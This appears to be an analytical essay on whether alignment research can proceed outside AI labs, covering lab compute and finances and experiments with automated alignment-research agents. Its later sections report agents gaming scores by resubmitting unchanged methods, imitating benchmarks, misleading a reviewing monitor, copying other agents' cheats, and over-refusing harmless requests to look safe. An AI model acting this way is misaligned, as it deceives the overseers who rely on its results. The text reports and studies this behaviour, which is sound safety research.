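If every lab did withdraw its best models, outsiders would still have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that from January 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by four months on average, a capability gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Ruthenis expected the Chinese government to stop companies such as DeepSeek from releasing their models. That could still happen, but no government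 can easily recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

Another advantage of open-weight models for alignment research is that people can look inside them. An interpretability researcher can read every activation in an open model, but paying for Fable 5.2 doesn't give her access to its activations. What she learns from the open model may not hold for the stronger closed ones, though.

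### How labs divide their computing power

Teixeira predicted that labs would keep more of their chips for their own research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column gives Arb Research's upper bounds on the number of safety staff that year.

| Developer | Chips in use (median estimate) | 90 percent range | Safety teams' share of staff |
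|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | under 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | under 3% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | under 5% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | under 2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | under 1% |

Wentworth was right that no single lab has all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and by its median estimates three of the five developers each had at least a million. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

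The division of computing power between research and customers is harder to establish. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half for serving customers. Research had a larger share in 2024. Teixeira predicted the opposite shift, but OpenAI's total grew so fast that research still gained computing power. Half of the 2025 total is more than twice the roughly 386,000 chips that OpenAI had in total at the end of 2024.

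Anthropic leaned further toward research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40. At the three companies Epoch AI compared, including OpenAI, final training runs made up only a small share of research spending. At OpenAI, most of the rest went to experiments. An outside team that could afford one large training run would therefore still lack most of the computing power a lab's researchers use.

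All these figures predate the agents that can do several days of research alone, so they can't show whether such agents make labs keep more chips for themselves. There are some signs that serving customers and labs' own work compete for chips. Anthropic scheduled its training around peak customer hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June it included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately after that until it had enough capacity (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). Labs also can't always move chips from customers to research. When a cloud company such as Amazon serves a lab's model from its own data centers, the lab may be unable to reassign those chips, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

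If Teixeira is right, outsiders may first notice a rise in the price of using the models. Suppose a lab earns $50 from customers for an hour on a group of chips, but comes to believe that the same hour is worth $100 to its own research. The lab could stop serving customers, or it could raise its price to $100. If it raised the price, the models would still be on sale, as Wentworth argues, but outsiders would be unable to keep up, as Teixeira argues.

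### Why Anthropic has to keep selling

Anthropic's securities filings show that it is under strong commercial pressure. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth slowed and it made an operating loss (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and followed $5 billion of spending on short-term computing (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

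A company with those bills can't stop selling its best product for long unless it finds another source of income. The in-house start-ups that Ruthenis imagined don't yet exist on that scale.

However, Anthropic is raising the money to fund research as well as to serve customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop," Anthropic's phrase for agents that can build and train their own successors. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. On that reading, sales to the public pay for research that could make those sales less important. The filing gives outsiders good reason to expect access for the next year or two, but much less reason to expect it once agents can build their own successors.

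### What labs plan to automate, and whom they employ

Anthropic has been the most open about its plans to automate AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gives a more than 60 percent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The plans cover AI development as a whole and don't specify which alignment agendas would get agents.

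The labs' existing teams are a better guide to that. In Arb Research's 2025 list, Anthropic had teams for scalable oversight, alignment evaluations, interpretability, control, stress-testing, and Claude's character and welfare. Google DeepMind had teams for oversight, interpretability and control, and engineers working on automated alignment research. Arb Research listed no agent foundations team at either lab. The closest is probably Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses mathematics to study what an AI system has an incentive to do. Across the industry, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, compared with three on infra-Bayesianism.

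The labs also differ in what they have published about their alignment plans. Google DeepMind had a long paper on its approach to safety, and Anthropic had published research directions that it recommended to others. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of Boaz Barak, a researcher there. Someone following Jurkovic's rule therefore has more information for estimating whether Google DeepMind or Anthropic will use a piece of work than whether OpenAI will.

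Lab leaders may not fully decide what their human researchers work on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on," in a remark that Arb Research collected. If he meant it, some unfashionable agendas may survive in labs today because a valued employee insists on them. An AI agent has no job offer from a rival lab to use as leverage. Replacing researchers with agents could therefore give leaders more control over a lab's agenda than they have ever had, even if their own opinions stay the same.

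At Anthropic, those leaders are a small group. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. An independent trust generally elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Boards appoint the executives who could assign agents to interpretability.

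### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A lab could reassure people about this by promising a fixed share of its computing power to alignment research. OpenAI did so in July 2023, when it promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, left. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount and had repeatedly refused the team's requests. At the end of 2025, Arb Research still found no named successor to the team.

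The promise covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of the company's total even if OpenAI had kept it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of that year. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or 1.2 percent of what it was using two years later. OpenAI may have counted chips that it had ordered but not yet received, so the promised amount could be higher. A more useful promise would be a share of whatever the lab is spending on research at the time, with an outsider allowed to check the accounts.

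### What an outsider can buy

An AI agent's time is cheap compared with a person's. In an Anthropic experiment with automated alignment researchers, it cost about $22 an hour. At that price, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours, or about 23 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. The three people who worked on infra-Bayesianism in 2025 would need more than seven years to work that many hours.

The sum leaves out several things that a lab has and an outsider lacks:

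- **Stronger internal models.** Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public had anything similar, and a lab's own staff can start using a model earlier still.
- **Access to model internals.** Someone who pays by the token sees what the model writes but not its activations, so she can't use most interpretability tools on it.
- **Large training runs.** Experiments on scheming that arises in pretraining would cost far more than $1 million.

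It also leaves out the time a person needs to check the results. If each agent-hour produced one page of mathematics and a theorist could check 20 pages an hour, she would need more than a year of full-time work to check them all. For agent foundations, which needs neither access to model internals nor training runs, her time would probably be a tighter limit than money.

Some outsiders have far more than $1 million. Resolution, a research organization formerly named Sequent, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It plans to use scale and automation to increase confidence in alignment, and posts by its researcher Jacob Pfau describe experiments with debate. At $22 an hour for agents, a quarter of the grant would buy about 900 working years, which is plenty for an agenda that now has three researchers.

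That $160 million is still small next to a lab's spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which comes to $160 million in a little over a day. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If 60 percent of that went to research, as in 2025, and safety teams got 5 percent of the research share, in line with the upper limit on their share of staff, they would have had $300 million for the quarter. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true figure, but the example shows why Jurkovic cares so much about lab leaders. Raising or lowering the safety teams' share by one percentage point would change their budget by $60 million a quarter.

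Researchers without a large grant can get support in other ways. Britain's AI Security Institute does its own alignment research and funds other people's. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, offered grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, runs a program of supervised safety research for newcomers. Labs also give away some access, though often not much. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough to run one agent for about 45 hours at $22 an hour.

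These routes mostly support agendas that somebody already recognizes. A grant committee, like a lab executive, has to be able to judge the work proposed to it. But there are many committees with different tastes, so an obscure agenda gets several chances. If agents are cheap enough, a theorist can also pay for a first result herself and apply afterwards.

### Evidence that would settle the question

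Much of this dispute is about numbers that labs know but don't publish. For each new model, a lab could publish the dates when its own researchers, vetted outsiders and the public first got access. If the time between the first and last dates grew from two months to six while research sped up, Ruthenis's worry would have come true, regardless of which models were on sale. Labs could also report what share of their computing power goes to customers, to research and to safety. If research's share kept rising as agents improved, that would support Teixeira.

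Outsiders could measure how much the lag hinders their work by giving the same ten open problems to the best model on sale and to one from four months earlier, with the same budget, and asking experts to rank the results without knowing which model produced them. If the results on agent foundations were nearly identical, that would suggest its researchers can work outside the labs without losing much. If the newer model were much better at designing audits, auditors would have good reason to seek jobs at a lab.

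## What experiments with automated alignment researchers found

Having many agents and chips helps an agenda only if the agents can do useful research on it. In 2026 Anthropic and Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, published experiments in which Claude models did alignment research with little human help. The agents usually raised the score they were asked to improve. It is harder to tell how much safer their methods would make a real model, and the answer differs between experiments.

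### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision simulates the scalable oversight problem on a small scale. A weak model stands in for human supervisors and labels examples, sometimes wrongly. Researchers then look for a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the student had four billion, both tiny by current standards. The two models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

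The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the student scores after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, so the gap is 20 points. A student with a PGR of zero scores 60 percent, the same as its teacher. A student with a PGR of 0.23 scores 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6 percent, and one with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4 percent.

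Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a score. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since they started with the researchers' code, worked more hours and could invent new methods, but the margin is still very large.

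The 0.97 is probably a little inflated, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could use the test for practice. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods rather than for judging the final result. They found that limiting submissions stopped the resulting cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

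Results on tasks the agents had not been working on are better evidence. The researchers used two of the agents' methods, adjusting only their settings, to train students to check mathematics and computer code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but did more harm than good in coding. This method relied on what the student could do before any training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

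The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, though Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call it the agents' most effective. The report describes no such test of the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and they didn't try better ones. One failed attempt with a lower-scoring method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't work on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

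A bigger difference from the real problem is that the researchers needed correct labels to calculate every score. People supervising an AI that knows more than they do won't have them. They would have to develop a method on questions they can answer and trust it on questions they can't, and the second method's failure in coding shows how that could go wrong.

Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to judge less clearly defined work, such as planning a research project. That would help agendas whose results are hard to check, but the experiment didn't test whether such training works.

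The agents' methods were at least understandable. Wen and colleagues understood and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to devise them.

### Training out ten known failures

In August, Chen and colleagues turned to ten faults that chatbots actually have, including deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and started again. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using benchmark data, and a monitoring model read their code before each run.

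The researchers used three to five benchmarks to measure each failure. For each benchmark, they calculated the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these percentages with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. The invented examples below show how this differs from an ordinary average.

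| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

The score multiplies progress across the benchmarks, so an agent that makes no progress on one gets no credit for the others. This prevents it from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in nearly all tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. Together, these results are good evidence that the agents changed the models'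 behavior and didn't just learn to pass particular tests.

That success depended on having several benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes, in the appendices to its blog version, what happened when agents had only one. In one case they worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the benchmark it was built for. On two others it closed 2 percent and minus 11.9 percent, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three teams working on jailbreaks, with one benchmark each, also raised their own scores but made almost no average difference on tests they hadn't seen.

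Even with several benchmarks, the later gains in benchmark score may add little safety. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two failures and audited four from each ranking with Petri, which rates behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. On deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, so the top-ranked method was no better than the mid-ranked one. With so few methods, they can't tell whether progress stops or only slows down. But a lab that kept its agents working on deception until the benchmark score stopped rising might have raised the score in the second half of the run without making the model any safer.

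The fixes also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. In the paper's appendices, instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points with five of them. The methods still passed a check on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, because it was too small to catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for all ten. Anthropic writes that the methods didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but the paper's wording, that they "largely" preserved capability, is more accurate.

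Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when twelve agents spent a week on ten kinds of misbehavior at once, first with a model of 32 billion parameters and then with one of 72 billion. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the first and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the second. On the smaller model, the best safety score was 48, more than twice the winner's 22, but that submission had failed the researchers' checks because it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and if nobody had thought of the check beforehand, the agents would have delivered a model with an excellent safety score that refused too many harmless requests.

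### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of that many noisy results exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents needed only a method that did both to get ahead. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average to get ahead.

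Anthropic's example of the result is deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods by trying far more of them than people can, and people would then refine the best. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting chips, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A test of who is better at the research itself would have to give people, like the agents, 48 hours to train models and see scores, and would preferably include researchers from the leading labs.

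### An agent that trained a stronger model

One experiment comes close to the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. Chen and colleagues gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. The agent could create training data for it but not new training methods.

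In about 60 hours, the agent, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

The agent was trying to improve its score on a Petri audit, and the 65 percent comes from that same audit. The audit covers ten failures, and Anthropic's full training presumably aims at many things the audit doesn't measure. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent did nine-tenths of the work of aligning Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If that later training undid the fix, a lab would have to repeat it or find another.

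Chen and colleagues expect three problems if labs rely on this approach:

- **Failures without a benchmark.** Some failures are new or rare, so nobody has built a test for them and agents have no score to raise. The researchers suggest training a model to predict which new failures a successor will have, using earlier generations as examples.
- **Slower progress.** Agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so every experiment would take much longer. Alignment could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Forecasting which experiments will work might save some of the time.
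- **Cheating by the researchers.** A future agent that cared more about its score might tamper with the evaluation or hide unfavorable runs. The researchers propose using AI control methods to catch this.

The first problem gives labs a reason to keep other agendas going. Agents can train out a failure only after someone has noticed it, described it and found a way to measure it. Auditors and theorists do some of that work, as theorists did with deceptive alignment.

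### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) looks more closely at what agents do while their scores are rising. In each of three case studies, researchers gave a handful of Claude agents a task, a score and a shared leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. To follow what the agents were doing, the researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition. The copy could lie, but the researchers found the answers surprisingly informative.

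In the first run, agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts, such as a link between the color red, dogs and triangles, without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily and the run produced good work, but the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had noticed that the scores were noisy and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping one would score well by luck. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, missed these episodes and reported that all the agents had stayed focused.

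The second run was the most successful, although its score was useless because the agents reached the maximum almost immediately. They had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training, which safety researchers do to learn how hard such behaviors are to remove. After reaching the maximum score, the agents designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, much the same thing happened.

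The third run went worst. The researchers asked for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading to the AI safety researchers who talk to it, and had AI judges score the drafts. The agents found that the same text could score 3.0 one time and 5.75 another. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of a better score. The researchers told them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a draft of their own, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A second attempt with a different Claude model had the same problem.

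Arcadia Impact concludes that its best runs are those in which agents don't prioritize the score. It thinks the useless score in the second run freed them to pursue what the researchers wanted. Another explanation is that agents can test for themselves whether a hidden behavior survives training, so they had something better to work toward when the score stopped being useful. They had no comparable test for the blog post once they stopped trusting the judges. If this explanation is right, removing the score would help only on tasks whose results agents can check in some other way. The researchers also suspect that setting the blog post's conclusion in advance encouraged the agents to cheat.

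In all three runs the output was hard to judge. As a run went on, agents came to describe their work in jargon that outsiders could barely follow. The researcher on the first run judged the output too generously, while the researcher on the repeat of the third run wrongly dismissed all of it. One agent in that repeat had restarted with an empty memory and begun collecting real evidence from an online forum, though it went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place.

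Wen and colleagues had much less trouble understanding their agents' work, perhaps because they mainly had to understand the best methods rather than everything that happened in a run. Chen and colleagues made every agent write a short paper explaining its method before it trained anything. A lab could require such papers on any agenda, though a clear description of the method doesn't prove that the agent obtained its results honestly.

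### How often agents cheated

Agents cheated in all three bodies of work. In the study by Wen and colleagues, they exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept lucky results and obtained answers they weren't supposed to have. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

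Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the model that reviewed proposals, with some cases counted under both. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

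The true rate of cheating may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases and might share blind spots with the agents, which ran on the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

### How cheating spreads between agents

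These research agents could read one another's results, which seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one run on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1 percent of the gap instead of 23.3 percent, though a single run is weak evidence. But agents can also learn from one another how to cheat.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so an honest solution would always fail it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94 percent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of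 those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest teammates could reduce copying more if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents copied it despite a warning.

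The habit of cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others, but all of them followed the rules on the next problem. Starting each project with fresh agents might therefore be an easy precaution.

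It is unclear how far this applies to alignment research. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most of the agents ran the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it is unwise to assume any company's models are immune.

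If the effect carries over, it complicates the proposal in *Symposium* for a shared history of agents' work, because that history would also show later agents every cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. A lab could keep a description of what went wrong but leave out the working code, so later agents would learn what to avoid without having code to copy.

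### Which agendas the evidence covers

Training out known failures has by far the best evidence that it would survive handoff to an AI workforce. At least on small models, agents can already do most of the work that comes after choosing the benchmarks and before testing the winning method.

For scalable oversight, the evidence covers only one technique, on two tiny models, with correct answers available for scoring. No experiment tested whether agents could improve debate or help people judge research they don't understand. Arcadia Impact's second run suggests that agents can also build and stress-test deliberately flawed models, which auditors need, but the run covered only one task with one repeat.

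In these studies, agents used interpretability mainly as a source of tools. In the main run on sycophancy, 74 percent of the agents' methods steered the model's activations. Simpler interpretability tools could therefore survive as part of other agendas, even if nobody assigns agents to interpretability itself. The experiments provide no evidence on whether agents could explain how a whole network works.

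No one asked agents to put together an overall safety assessment either, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that work to be hard to supervise. An agent could succeed at everything Chen and colleagues tested and still be bad at deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

The experiments also leave out theoretical safety research, agent foundations and work on values. The task most like conceptual research was Arcadia Impact's blog post, which went badly. But that result is a poor guide to how agents would do in agent foundations, where they could at least prove theorems and would not have to argue for a conclusion someone chose in advance.

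## Whether AI researchers choose their own directions

Jurkovic hoped that agents might take up agendas their labs ignore. To do that, an agent would have to choose its own problem, but in both of Anthropic's experiments people chose the problems and left only the methods to the agents. An agent assigned to reduce sycophancy could retrain the model on better answers or steer its activations, but it couldn't decide that sycophancy mattered less than a theory of agency. Its choice of method still gives weak evidence about how it would choose a problem, since an agent that sticks to the standard method when free to try anything seems unlikely to pick an unusual agenda.

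### Nine agents with and without directions

Wen and colleagues ran their weak-to-strong experiment with two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team started from a different, loosely worded research direction, while the other team got no directions. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

The researchers also had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. They measured how widely the agents were spread across the families at each moment with Shannon entropy:

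H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, and families with no agents add nothing. The table shows the formula's values for nine agents.

| How the nine agents divide | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 bits |
| Eight in one family, one in another | 0.50 bits |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 bits |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 bits |

The agents kept trying a range of methods when they were given directions, but otherwise they soon converged on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself.

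Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Agents working from this pool did much worse than agents given loose directions. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance without removing it. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had committed to them wasted time.

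The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is mildly encouraging for neglected agendas, since it suggests that experts dismiss some good ideas. But the agents tried these directions because somebody assigned them, and undirected agents would probably have skipped some of them too.

Wen and colleagues suggest that automated research may need variety more than taste, if taste means picking directions that turn out well. That is plausible when every idea gets a score within hours, because a lab can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. A lab can't choose among seven research agendas this way. Agent foundations, for example, might produce nothing measurable for years, so someone has to judge in advance whether it is worth the wait.

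### Convergence on the dominant literature

Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence when agents tried to train out known failures. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known earlier approach. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The agents had all read the same literature survey before they started, which probably contributed to the convergence.

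The agents could change course, though. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they mostly began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and switched to preference optimization when it scored better. So agents can leave a popular method when another scores better, but they would have no such score when choosing between research agendas.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people could choose better starting points. They ran 30 teams that each began with one idea from an experienced safety researcher, and 30 that chose their own direction. The teams given an idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it before they could abandon it, and they did no better than the teams that chose their own.

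The researchers note that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, since both groups read the same human-written literature. The agents may also have been able to think of most of the ideas themselves. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. AI judges also rated the human ideas slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods, at 36 versus 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 versus 42 for power seeking.

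Giving agents several human ideas at once didn't help either. In the appendices, Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of team working on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. Some teams had no human idea, some shared one, and some had a different idea for each of their five agents. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but lost that advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds were near 0.4 bits, roughly what ten methods from one family and one from another would give. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

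Across all ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of the agents' ideas and their scores. Variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during a run while the score kept improving. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they plotted the best score so far, which can't go down. The agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. That might mean early exploration matters, or only that early gains are easier.

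### Forcing agents to be novel

Perhaps agents can have unusual ideas but don't offer them by default. Chen and colleagues tested this on two failures by having an AI judge with web search rate how surprising each proposed method would be to someone who knew the literature. Agents could train only methods that scored above 60 out of 100.

The winning methods became much more novel, rising from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. They did at least as well on the benchmarks, but the Petri audits gave mixed results:

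| Failure | Benchmark score with the filter | Petri audit with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Better | Worse, and barely safer than the untrained model |
| Power seeking | About the same | Much safer |

A lab using only the benchmarks would have kept the filter for sycophancy, although the audit found a worse model, and would have seen no reason to use it for power seeking, although it helped a great deal there. With only one filtered run per failure, some of this may be chance. Still, the agents could produce unusual methods once something stopped them from submitting the usual ones.

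A similar filter could make agents propose unusual agendas, but it would only show that an agenda was surprising, and many surprising agendas are bad.

### How both experiments can be right

Wen and colleagues found that different starting directions helped a lot, while Chen and colleagues found that they didn't help. This may be partly because they chose different problems. Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, where existing methods worked poorly, so agents that stayed close to the literature had little to build on. Chen and colleagues studied sycophancy and jailbreaks, which have large literatures with methods that work reasonably well, so a team could make good progress without straying far from them.

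Another difference is that Wen and colleagues' successful team had loose directions that left agents to work out the details, while Chen and colleagues gave agents complete proposals. Complete ideas written in advance also did badly in the weak-to-strong experiment, although Claude had written those. Perhaps it helps to give agents a broad area to stay in rather than a particular idea to start from.

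The experiments conflict on whether different starting points keep agents' work different. They did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but in Chen and colleagues' the differences vanished within about 20 methods. Because Chen and colleagues' teams soon became equally uniform, their result is weak evidence on whether lasting variety would have helped. But they repeated each condition seven times, while Wen and colleagues describe one team for each condition, so the large benefit from directions could be partly luck.

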